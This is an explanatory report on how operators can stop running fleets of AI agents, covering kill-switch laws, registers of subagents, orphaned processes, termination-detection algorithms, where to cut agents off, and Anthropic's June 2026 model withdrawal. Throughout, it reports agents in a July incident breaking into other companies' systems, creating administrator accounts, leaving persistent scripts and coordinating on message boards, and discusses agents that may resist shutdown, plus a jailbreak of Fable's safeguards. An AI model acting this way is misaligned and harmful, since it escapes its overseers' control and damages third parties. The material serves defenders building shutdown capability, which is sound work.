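Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Most of these let an authority suspend a service or require a company to withdraw it. Just three provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on digital services and Vietnam's AI law. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam requires developers and providers to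 fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and also lets government agencies order a suspension.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The high-risk category includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but an agent that books holidays would probably fall outside it. The supplier must build in the stop mechanism, and the company using the system assigns the people who may operate it, but no public authority has the power to operate it.

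The wording suits a single machine with an operator beside it. It does not define a safe state for an agent that has charged a customer but not yet booked the room. It also does not specify how quickly 4,000 instances have to stop, or whether the button must stop their subagents too. The Act separately allows the European Commission to make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power covers the model's availability and would leave any unfinished actions for someone else to deal with.

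### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would be the first to give a federal official power over AI systems in operation. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

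Such a company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes a system's unintended conduct if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. It also includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and the pursuit of goals that nobody intended, so the Secretary could sometimes act before there were casualties.

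The company could ask for reconsideration of an order within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and five days without an answer would count as a refusal. It could also go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would then check by audit or inspection. Most rules require less proof that a stop was complete. But the list of required capabilities does not mention the credentials that agents hold or the actions they have left unfinished.

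The bill also tells the department to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. Its measures range from slowing a system down to shutting it off, and include moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to take into account the risk of a stop disrupting critical infrastructure.

The bill would probably not have helped much in July. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test, most of them on a model that OpenAI did not sell. One could argue that agents that break into another company are no longer being tested, but the bill does not define structured testing. The timing of the draft may explain the poor fit, since the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.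 The bill would also give a company 15 days to report an incident, which is slow for this purpose, since OpenAI shut down the last known checkpoint ten days after its alert.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, but Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggests that he may have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects on which the parties still cooperate.

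## Finding every instance and subagent

After deciding to stop a fleet, an operator needs a list of what to stop. Anything missing from the list will keep running, as OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint did until 29 July.

### What the register has to record

A register of instances is a database with one entry for each running copy. The entry for Dana's agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Dana's agent | Use during a stop |
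|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent 2217 | Directs the stop order to this instance and no other |
| Model version | The exact release or checkpoint | Finds every instance of a faulty model |
| Owner | Bookings team, acting for Dana | Shows whom to consult and whom to warn |
| Host | Server 14 | Shows where to kill the process |
| Credentials | Airline token, email account | Shows what to withdraw |
| Parent | None | Shows what might start the agent again |
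| Children | Agent 2391, searching for hotels | Shows what else to stop |
| Scheduled jobs | Fare check at 18:00 | Shows what will start later |

Names don't reliably identify agents because they can be reused. Anthropic explains that a new subagent in Claude Code can take an earlier one's name, so the software checks that a name still refers to the same agent before it delivers a message. A stop order needs the same check. Even a unique ID doesn't show whether an agent is running, because a finished subagent keeps its old ID when it resumes.

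The model version can change during a task. Claude Code users can set up fallback models, and if a subagent's model becomes unavailable, the subagent switches to the first fallback that accepts its request. If a provider withdrew the original model, a register filled in only at the start of the task would list the subagent under a model it no longer used.

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used one password for Artifactory. If a log records only a shared password, operators can't tell which of thousands of instances used it.

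An agent should not be responsible for writing its own entry, because it might fail to do so. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent that wants to delegate must ask a service on its host machine. The service checks the agent's permissions, logs the new task and queues it in a single database transaction, so either all three steps happen or none does. Without the transaction, a crash between the steps could leave a subagent running with no entry. This works for agents that go through the service, and the paper assumes that agents don't try to evade it. The July agents started their own programs outside any approved route.

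Every part of the system must also be able to reach the register. *Interrupt and Resume* explains that version 6 of the Helix Agents framework kept its list of running agents in each process's memory, so an interrupt that arrived at one process returned an error if the agent was running in another. Version 7 writes the interrupt to stored state instead.

### Recording who started whom

Together, the parent and child entries form a delegation tree. OpenAI's hosted agent service records one as the work proceeds. Suppose Dana's agent were running there and delegated the hotel search:

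1. The harness creates the subagent, and the session's event stream reports its new ID.
2. The record of the create action includes the ID of the agent that requested it, which links the child to Dana's agent.
3. When the subagent runs a command, the record of that turn includes the subagent's ID. For the main agent, this field is empty.

An operator can follow the links down from Dana's agent to everything it started, or trace a suspicious command back to the agent that ran it. The tree alone doesn't show what is still running. OpenAI points out that a completed create action does not mean the subagent has finished its task.

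Such trees can become large. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation and 20 running at once in a session, with no limit on the total over time. If the travel company's 4,000 agents were Claude Code sessions, they could have up to 80,000 subagents running at once. Codex had tighter defaults in June 2026, with one layer of subagents and six open threads. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns that deeper nesting can lead to repeated rounds of delegation.

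An operator following the tree needs to check branches even when their parent has finished. When a program rather than a person runs Claude Code, a subagent waits only for the children it started in the foreground, so a background child can outlast it and report to the main conversation instead.

### How orphans arise

A subagent receives its task when it starts, so it can continue without its parent. Kahana wrote on Stanford Law School's CodeX blog in March 2026 that "killing the parent does not recall the children." Kelly quotes this in an article for Waxell, which sells controls for agents.

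Ordinary programs behave the same way. On Linux, a process normally keeps running when its parent ends, and the operating system gives it a new parent. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that tests the agent had started were still using a lot of processing power after the editor closed. The system listed its own startup process as their parent, so the link to the agent was lost. A register should therefore store the parent when the child starts.

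Programmers can arrange for child processes to end when their parent does, but many clean-up methods rely on the parent to carry them out. processx, a library for running programs from the R language, has five clean-up mechanisms, but its documentation describes only two as handling a crash of the parent. One is a signal that Linux sends to the child, and the other is a separate supervisor process.

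Some software deliberately detaches work so that it continues after an interruption. According to Anthropic, when the process behind a Claude Code background session stops or restarts, the session's background commands and subagents carry over to its next process. Deleting the session stops everything it carried over. An operator can also turn this carryover off, so that the work ends with the process.

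Work on another provider's machines is easier to miss because it appears on a different company's list. Runloop, which rents computers to agents, documents a setup where the model runs in OpenAI's cloud and the agent's commands run on a Runloop machine. Finding every part of this agent requires both OpenAI's session list and Runloop's machine list. Runloop's guide includes rules to avoid leaving sessions or machines behind.

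The July agents also left work running on other companies' systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran a script on Hugging Face's servers to check a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. The script didn't need a model to keep checking, so stopping every instance at OpenAI would not have ended it. In May, agents in an unrelated test set up web proxies on Hugging Face's hosting service. Those proxies would not have appeared on any list of OpenAI's own machines.

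### What happens when someone cancels a coding agent

In some harnesses, such as CoderClaw, stopping an agent that coordinates others also stops its subagents. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* documents commands to list a session's subagents and to kill one or all of them. In June, Codex users could ask Codex to stop a subagent, which relied on the model to act on the request.

In Claude Code, Claude can send a message to restart a subagent that it stopped earlier. If a person stopped the subagent and hasn't since resumed it, the software rejects Claude's message and returns a notice that someone cancelled the agent.

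Subagents can leave many processes behind when they finish. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026) collects three bug reports about this in Codex. One user found 1,319 defunct Codex processes and 1,537 orphaned helper processes, together using about 37 gigabytes of memory and 40 gigabytes of disk space used as memory. The other two reports, from April 2026, describe 791 leftover processes and 213 leftover pairs of processes. Many of these were tool servers, the small programs through which an agent uses a browser or some other service.

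A leftover tool server doesn't choose actions, so these reports are mainly about wasted memory, but the server may still hold a credential. In *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, a user reports that Codex started a set of tool servers for each subagent and left them running until Codex closed. The example is a GitHub server that reads its settings from a file that would usually contain an access token.

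SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* reposts a similar complaint that Claude Code's subagents themselves kept running after their parent session crashed, timed out or even exited normally. The repost attributes the problem to a different product, so its explanation is not reliable. None of these reports shows how common the problem is, and later versions may have fixed it.

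Lists can also contain agents that no longer exist. In *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, a Cursor user describes interrupted subagents that were still listed as working although no process was running for them. The "Stop All" button did not remove them. A reply in another Cursor thread, *CLI: GPT-5.6 Sol starts tons of tasks, and they never finish*, says that interrupted requests can leave such entries behind, and that this happens more often with GPT-5.6 Sol because it starts more subagents in parallel.

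A user looking only at the screen may be unable to tell the two errors apart. *Antigravity Icon says "X Agents Running"* describes a user who kept seeing six agents listed in Google's coding application after killing and restarting it, and could not find out what they were. An operator who gets used to phantom entries may dismiss an agent that is actually running.

Even an accurate list may cover only part of what is running. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has separate views for background sessions, background tasks within a session, and workflows. The view of background sessions omits their subagents and any conversations open in other terminals. It also covers only one machine, so a company running agents on hundreds of servers would have to build the combined list itself.

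### Block new starts, then count

A complete list still goes out of date if agents keep starting others. Suppose the travel company has 500 orchestrators, agents that mainly delegate work, and each starts one subagent a minute. Together they start about 8.3 subagents a second. If the register takes 10 seconds to produce a list of what was running when the operator asked, the list will be missing about 83 subagents when it arrives. The number missing is the number of orchestrators, times the rate at which each starts subagents, times the time it takes to produce the list.

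Reading the servers one after another gives a slightly better list, because the later entries are fresher. By the end, the entries would be five seconds old on average, so the list would be missing about 42 subagents.

The gap grows while the operator acts on the list. If stopping all 500 orchestrators takes a minute at a steady pace, each runs for another 30 seconds on average, and together they start another 250 subagents. Including the first 83, about 333 subagents are then not on the operator's list, and the orchestrators that started them have all been stopped.

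Listing again would find them, provided that subagents cannot start others. If they can, the missing ones may have children of their own by then, and each new list has the same weakness as the first. The operator can avoid this by working in the following order:

1. Block new starts, and wait until any that the system has already accepted have either appeared in the register or failed.
2. List every instance.
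3. Stop everything on the list.
4. List again, and repeat the last two steps until nothing remains. Keep the block in place throughout.

The block has to cover every way in which an instance can begin, including timers, automatic restarts and resumed sessions. Claude Code's limit of 20 subagents, for example, doesn't cover all of them. When a session reaches the limit, an attempt to start another subagent fails, and Claude gets an error message with an instruction not to retry. But resuming a finished subagent doesn't check the limit, and workflow agents have separate limits, so an operator can't prevent every new start by setting the subagent limit to its minimum.

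Blocking starts is also much less disruptive than stopping the fleet, because existing instances can continue their own work, although anything that depends on new subagents would have to wait. An operator could therefore block starts as soon as a serious alert arrives and investigate while the fleet is no longer growing. In July, OpenAI began stopping runs but didn't block ExploitGym outright until the next day, which left time for new runs to start.

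OpenAI is building a halting tool that would find test workloads across the company by the type of workload, the type of agent or the test they are running. Responders could then issue one order to halt every match, without first collecting thousands of IDs. In July, they would have needed to select by test to catch both models that were taking ExploitGym, and also by agent to catch the research model in any other tests.

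Such a tool depends on accurate labels. A script that an agent left on another company's server has no label, and a program that the agent started for itself probably wouldn't have one either. Another limitation is that the plan covers tests, whereas the agents' first message board began in a training run. OpenAI wants responders to be able to stop workloads "quickly and conclusively", but they would still need to check afterwards that everything had stopped.

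### Two algorithms for checking that work has ended

Computer scientists have studied how to confirm that a spreading computation has finished since long before there were AI agents. In 1980, Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, considered a network in which one machine receives a task from outside, and a machine can pass work to others only after receiving some itself. A tree of agents has this form. Their method adds a receipt for every piece of work:

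1. Each agent counts the pieces of work it has sent out for which it has not yet had a receipt.
2. An agent remembers who sent the first piece of work that made it active. That sender is its parent for now.
3. It can send receipts for any later pieces of work at any time.
4. It sends the receipt for the first piece last, when it has finished and its own count of missing receipts is zero.

Suppose Dana's agent delegates the hotel search to a subagent, which asks another agent to check prices. The price checker finishes first and sends a receipt to the hotel agent, which can then finish and send one to Dana's agent. If Dana's agent completes its own work early, it still has to wait for the hotel agent's receipt before sending its own to the operator. When the operator receives that receipt, the whole tree has finished.

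Dijkstra and Scholten proved that this final receipt will arrive once all the work is over and cannot arrive sooner. The proof assumes that every machine follows the rules from the start and that no work travels outside the counted channels. If someone kills the hotel agent before it sends its receipt, Dana's agent waits forever, which is inconvenient but safe because the operator never gets a false confirmation.

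An agent that sends its receipt and then keeps working would produce a false confirmation. A timer that later wakes a finished agent, or a message board note that another agent picks up, would do the same, because timers and notes don't count as pieces of work. For a stop, the harness or the host, rather than the agent, should therefore send the receipts, and the operator has to remove timers separately.

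*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) addresses the problem of combining reports that machines make at different moments. Suppose server A passes the hotel search to server B. If the operator lists B before the search arrives and A after it has left, the search appears on neither list. If the operator lists A before the search leaves and B after it arrives, the search is counted twice.

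Their solution uses a marker, a special message that separates what a machine sent before its report from what it sent afterwards:

1. One machine records its own state, then sends a marker to every machine it can send work to, before sending them anything else.
2. A machine that receives its first marker records its own state, and records the connection the marker came through as empty. It then sends out markers in the same way.
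3. On each of its other incoming connections, it records any work that arrives after it recorded its own state and before the marker comes through. This work was in transit.
4. When every machine has received a marker on every incoming connection, the operator combines the records.

The combined snapshot is consistent, so the hotel search appears once, on server A, on server B or in transit between them. The snapshot may not match any single instant, and the number of running agents may have changed by the time the operator has it. Chandy and Lamport intended the method for facts that stay true once they become true, such as "computation has terminated". If the snapshot shows no agent running and no work in transit, that stays true as long as nothing can start a new agent. The method is therefore most useful for the last check, while new starts are still blocked.

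Chandy and Lamport assume that every machine cooperates, that connections deliver messages in order and without errors, and that the set of machines and connections is fixed. An instance that nobody knows about receives no marker and sends no report. Like the system of receipts, the snapshot can confirm that known agents have finished but cannot discover unknown ones.

### Counts that do not rely on the register

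To find unknown instances, an operator needs evidence that they produce whether or not anyone registered them. The travel company could compare its register with four other records:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inference traffic | Any instance still using the model | Scripts that need no model, and agents that are waiting |
| Gateway logs | Actions that pass through the gateway | Actions by any other route |
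| Cloud bills and machine lists | Machines that nobody has turned off | Machines on someone else's account, and recent use that is not yet on the bill |
| Credential use | Programs still acting with the company's authority | Programs that hold a credential but are not using it |

The records are most useful when they disagree. If the register is empty but the airline reports three new bookings with the company's token, some program is still running. If each instance had its own token, the airline's log would identify which instance made the bookings. If the register lists six agents but there are no matching processes and no inference traffic, those agents are probably not running.

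A provider may already collect some of these figures. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* explains that its hosted service records token usage, the amount of text the model processes, for main agents and subagents. An operator could look for usage that continues after a stop order. But this figure comes from the provider's own session records, so it would not show a subagent running on another company's model.

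The July 19 alert on credential use exposed what the lists had missed. During that day's break-in, agents also created load balancers, which direct internet traffic to servers, in OpenAI's public cloud account. An inventory of that account could have revealed the load balancers even after every agent had stopped.

An operator can also estimate how complete the register is by picking actions at random and tracing each to a registered instance, much as the outside investigators did with 100 messages from the July message board. Suppose the travel company traces 100 bookings and finds a registered agent behind every one. Unregistered agents could still have made up to about 3 per cent of all bookings, because at that rate a sample of 100 would miss them about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). A larger sample lowers this limit, but no sample of bookings will reveal an instance that has not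 yet made one.

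## Choosing where to cut an agent off

Once the travel company knows which instances to stop, it has to decide where to cut them off. It could send Dana's agent a message, kill its harness or refuse its bookings at the gateway. It could also revoke the airline token, cut off the model, disconnect the server or turn off the power. Some of these would also interrupt a lot of work that has nothing wrong with it.

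Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. For each, Perez names who usually controls it and explains how the activity can continue after a cutoff there. The table below adapts that list by combining the model with the servers that run it, since the provider usually controls both, and adding messages and credentials. Processors come up later, in the discussion of copies that the developer does not host.

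| Place | Who controls it | What it stops | What can continue | Harm to healthy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | Anyone who can write to the agent | Whatever the agent agrees to stop | Everything, if the agent ignores the message | Very low |
| Harness | The company running the agent, or its hosting service | New tool calls through that harness | Requests already sent, detached scripts, a restarted copy | Low, because other instances carry on |
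| Gateway | The company running the agent, or the service it uses | Chosen kinds of action | Actions by another route, work inside the sandbox | Low if the rule is narrow |
| Credentials | The service that issued them, or the company that holds them | New requests that need the credential | Actions using other credentials, sometimes sessions already open | Low for an agent's own credential, high for a shared one |
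| Inference | The model's provider, or whoever hosts the weights | New output from the model | Issued tool calls, scripts, agents that switch models | High if it covers a whole model |
| Host or network | The company or its cloud provider | Programs on that machine, or their traffic | Work on other machines, a replacement host | High if many instances share the machine |
| Power | The data center or the electricity company | All computing on the equipment | Everything elsewhere | Very high, with possible damage to logs |

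### What each cut misses

Sending the agent a message is the gentlest way to stop it, because the agent can finish its current booking and report what it has left undone. It is also the least reliable way, because models sometimes ignore such messages. An agent can also obey the wrong person. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of the agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A stop order therefore needs proof of who sent it, and Perez argues that the check should run outside the agent.

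A gateway can be much more selective than the other cuts. The travel company could block all purchases by agents on Tuesday's release while letting their fare searches continue. But the model would still be running. Perez notes that the agent's program may retry, try another tool or take another route. This cut therefore works only if every route to a purchase passes through the gateway. If the gateway blocks the airline's booking interface, an agent with a web browser might still buy the ticket on the airline's public site.

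Cutting off inference has the opposite weakness, because it stops the model from making new decisions but leaves actions already under way. Suppose the travel company loses access to its model. Of its 4,000 agents, 900 are waiting for model output, 500 have a tool call running, 200 have started scripts that don't need the model, and 2,400 are waiting for customers to reply. The 900 get errors immediately. The 500 tool calls continue, and those agents get errors only when their harnesses send back the results and request the next step. Each of the 2,400 looks normal until its customer replies.

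The 200 scripts are the lasting problem. If Dana's agent has written one that checks the fare every five minutes and buys a seat when the price falls below £150, it could still buy the seat the following week. To stop it, someone has to kill the script, block its purchase or revoke the credential it uses. But a leftover script can only do what its author wrote into it, while an agent with inference can look for a way around an obstacle. Cutting off inference is therefore more useful against a capable agent than one might expect from how much it misses.

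Revoking a credential stops everything that depends on it. Suppose all 4,000 agents share one airline token and 12 of them are faulty. Revoking the token also stops the 3,988 healthy agents. If the company's website uses the same token, customers can no longer buy tickets there, and staff may be unable to cancel the bad bookings. The airline cannot allow only the healthy requests, because every request arrives with the same token.

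Giving each agent its own token avoids this, though the company then has to issue and track 4,000 tokens. Services can also be slow to act on a revocation, and the company can't revoke credentials it doesn't know about. In July, OpenAI had to find and remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created or used.

Shutting down the host stops the scripts as well as the harness, but loses any work that exists only on that machine. In *Cloud agent error*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user lost work when an agent's machine became unreachable. Cursor had saved the conversation, but not the file changes the agent hadn't yet sent to GitHub. The machine came back about an hour later. An operator who shuts down a host on purpose has to make sure that recovery software doesn't replace it.

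Disconnecting the host from the network is often a better first step, because investigators can then examine the host's memory. Programs on the host can still alter local files, but they can no longer reach the airline.

Turning off the power adds little to this for an agent running in the cloud. It also stops other customers' work on the same equipment, and Perez warns that it can destroy or corrupt the logs needed to work out what happened. Standards for industrial machinery distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. A controlled stop suits servers better unless they have stopped responding to commands.

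In a footnote about the July incident, Perez adds the channel through which agents communicate as another place to cut them off. OpenAI cut such a channel when it took Artifactory offline on 5 July. This removed the message board the agents were using at the time, and OpenAI did not need a list of the board's users to do it. But any agent still running could carry on alone, and new instances started another board after the tests resumed.

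### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic cut off two models at the inference level by withdrawing them from all its customers. It had released both on 9 June, and they used the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

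On Thursday, Amazon called government officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Both models stayed up past that deadline.

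At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a written order, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as an export control directive. The order suspended all access to the two models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the statement. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

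The order did not bar Americans from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Knowing a user's location would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States. Account records would have been little help with business customers, since employees of many nationalities, and their agents, can send requests through one company account. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone.

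The government seems to have intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account of a call that night between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Amodei had realized the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Axios' *They screwed us* reports, citing a source close to Anthropic, that the company had already made a narrower cut by revoking Mythos access for one global telecommunications company. A provider can separate requests only by what it knows about them, and Anthropic knew which customer this was but did not know its users' nationalities.

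The cut took hours to reach users. Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm Eastern time, judging by the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Eleven minutes later, the developer Simon Willison could still use Fable. Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm. At 9:59 pm the script got an error message that recommended an older model, Opus 4.8. That was more than an hour after the notice and four hours and 38 minutes after the directive.

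Customers could also reach the models through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, so Anthropic needed Amazon's help to carry out the order, which Amazon's own report had prompted. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. A copy of the AWS notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) is timestamped 9:26 pm Eastern, about half an hour before Willison lost access through Anthropic. AWS kept Anthropic's other models running.

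Anthropic argued that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It later tested several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could also identify the software flaws Fable had identified in Amazon's report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

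Some customers had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organizations earlier that month. On Sunday 14 June, more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to ask the administration to lift the ban, because the ban had taken the best models away from defenders.

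Restoring the models took 19 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A US official told Axios that two federal bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, had found earlier changes inadequate.

Mythos came back first, for a set of American organizations that the government approved on 26 June. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Anthropic promised to restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* found that, after the model's return to AWS, one interface still returned an error saying the model did not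 exist.

### What happened to agents in the middle of a task

Neither of Anthropic's statements covers agents that were working when the models went offline, so the evidence comes from a few outside reports. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is the most direct. Its writer had a software development workflow running on Fable. The withdrawal stopped it "in its tracks", and the older Opus models were much less accurate at the same work.

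The State of AI reported that running sessions ended in errors while new requests went to a weaker model. Willison's script received an error and no reply from another model, so any automatic switch did not apply to direct requests like his. An error stops an agent in the fleet unless its harness has a fallback model, whereas a switch lets the agent continue with the same transcript, credentials and half-finished work, which the new model may not understand.

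Handing a session to another model can go badly even in ordinary use. O'Reilly describes a user whose session, before the shutdown, switched from Fable to Opus because Fable had refused a task. Opus couldn't operate the tools Fable had built. In the travel company's fleet, a replacement model might be able to buy a ticket but not use the program its predecessor had written to check for duplicate bookings.

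At 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison lost access, Anthropic's status log recorded elevated errors on Opus 4.8. They lasted 12 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Users and agents switching from Fable may have caused the errors. But Anthropic's models had similar errors on most days that week, so the timing could be a coincidence.

None of these reports traces an issued tool call to completion. Some calls were probably still running at 9:59 pm, and the withdrawal would not have stopped them.

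ServeTheHome concluded that companies need a router in front of important agents, to send their requests elsewhere when a model becomes unavailable. A router makes sense as protection against an outage, but it would also defeat a stop order at the inference level by moving the agents to another model. A company that uses a router has to be able to turn it off and to include the substitute models in its stop order.

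### Combining several cuts

Perez mainly criticizes the term "kill switch" for making stopping sound like a single technical act, when it also depends on law and institutions to settle who may stop a system and on what evidence. Perez also objects that existing legal provisions assume a single place to cut, which does not exist for an agent spread across several companies' machines. Perez would require whoever controls each site to maintain the ability to stop the agent there. Each cut in the table leaves different gaps, so one can cover what another misses. For example, cutting off inference prevents new decisions, while a gateway blocks the purchases that leftover scripts attempt.

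Suppose a gateway fails to stop 5 per cent of harmful bookings and revoking the airline token fails to stop 10 per cent. If the two failures are unrelated, using both cuts lets through only 0.5 per cent. But the same cause can make both fail. An agent that has gained administrator rights might give itself a new credential and also open a route around the gateway, as the July agents did in attacking OpenAI's systems. Each cut backs up the other only if the agent can't use the same access to undo both.

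Coordination is the other difficulty. Perez compares the problem with the response to Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to act together, and a participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". None of the forty laws, standards and policies in Perez's survey provides for a halt at several sites at once. Perez proposes a plan, made before deployment, that binds every company whose cooperation would be needed to stop the agent.

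The travel company could write much of this into its contracts with the airline, the cloud provider and the model's provider. It would need to agree with each of them on a person to call, a way to prove that the call is genuine, and a deadline for confirming that the agent has been cut off.

Vendors also offer products that stop agents, including CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch and MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch. Each product can cut an agent off only at points it controls. One that works through a gateway won't stop a script that bypasses the gateway, and one that kills processes needs access to the machine they run on. A claim that a product stops "the agent" doesn't specify which cuts it can make or what they stop, so a buyer can go through the table row by row and ask the vendor to demonstrate each cut on a test agent with a subagent, a running script and a second credential.

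Central control over a whole fleet also gives attackers a valuable target. Perez cites Triton, malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring a Saudi petrochemical plant to a safe state in an emergency. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Someone who took over an agent kill switch could halt agents that were working properly, or quietly disable the switch before an attack.

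### Copies on machines the developer does not control

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because customers used it as a service and could not download its weights, but it had to ask AWS to cut off access there. A developer that has published a model's weights can remove the download page but not the copies people already have. Hugging Face's responders ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines in July, so its maker, Z.ai, could not switch it off for them. A developer could not shut down a stolen copy of a closed model either.

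Other people control the remaining points where an agent can be cut off. Whoever runs the machine can stop the harness and the model. A cloud company can shut down a rented server if it can identify the right one. Failing that, the services the agent uses can refuse its requests, as Hugging Face did on 13 July without knowing whose agents it was blocking. This protects only the service that refuses, and the agents can still try others.

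Perez also points to proposals for control through the processors. A chip would stop working unless its manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its license. With this kind of lease, no stop order has to reach the machine, because the chip stops if nobody renews it. Export controls, by contrast, limit who can acquire a chip but don't govern how it operates afterwards.

Withholding such a license to stop a particular fleet would also stop everything else on the same processor, and the scheme would not cover chips without the mechanism. Someone would also have to decide when to refuse a renewal, and Perez notes that the scheme's value depends on that person's evidence. No law that Perez surveyed currently covers a deployment's servers, processors or power supply.

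The June withdrawal may have made this problem larger. ServeTheHome described it as a wake-up call about the importance of running AI locally, especially for critical work. A company that runs its model locally doesn't have to worry about losing it overnight, but the developer also loses the ability to stop that company's agents.

### Which cut to make first

The best order depends on whether the agents will cooperate and whether someone else holds their credentials. The table gives a suggested order for three cases. In all three, the operator should first block new starts, including those triggered by timers and automatic restarts.

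| Step | Faulty update | Hijacked agent | Agents that may resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse the harmful action at the gateway | Revoke the agent's credentials and end its open sessions | Cut off inference and the network together, without warning |
| 2 | Pause the harnesses after their current step | Disconnect its host from the network | Close the gateway and revoke credentials, including any the agents created |
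| 3 | Withdraw the faulty version | Stop the harness and any subagents | Close shared channels between agents |
| 4 | Kill any instance that fails to pause | Check other agents that read the same material | Kill remaining processes, and cut power if machines don't respond |

Suppose an update makes the travel company's agents book the wrong dates. The agents are not trying to avoid a stop, so the company can use the cuts that do the least damage. Blocking purchases at the gateway prevents further bad bookings within moments, and the agents can then pause in an orderly way. Cutting off inference first would produce thousands of errors, and many harnesses would retry. The company should leave the airline token active if it can, because staff will need it to cancel the bad bookings.

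When an agent has been hijacked, its credentials are the first thing to revoke. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and Dana's agent follows them and sends its airline token to an outsider. Killing the agent would not stop the outsider from using the token. If all 4,000 agents share the token, revoking it will interrupt the whole fleet, and the company has to weigh that against what the outsider could buy while the token still works. If the token has not leaked, the company can block Dana's agent at the gateway, issue a new token to the others and then revoke the old one.

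When agents may resist, the main danger is that a partial stop gives them time to respond. After Hugging Face shut the July agents out, they could still warn each other on their new message board and attack other systems. Cutting off their inference would have prevented them from making new plans, and cutting the network at the same moment would have contained the scripts they had left running. Sending them a polite message first would only have warned them of the shutdown.

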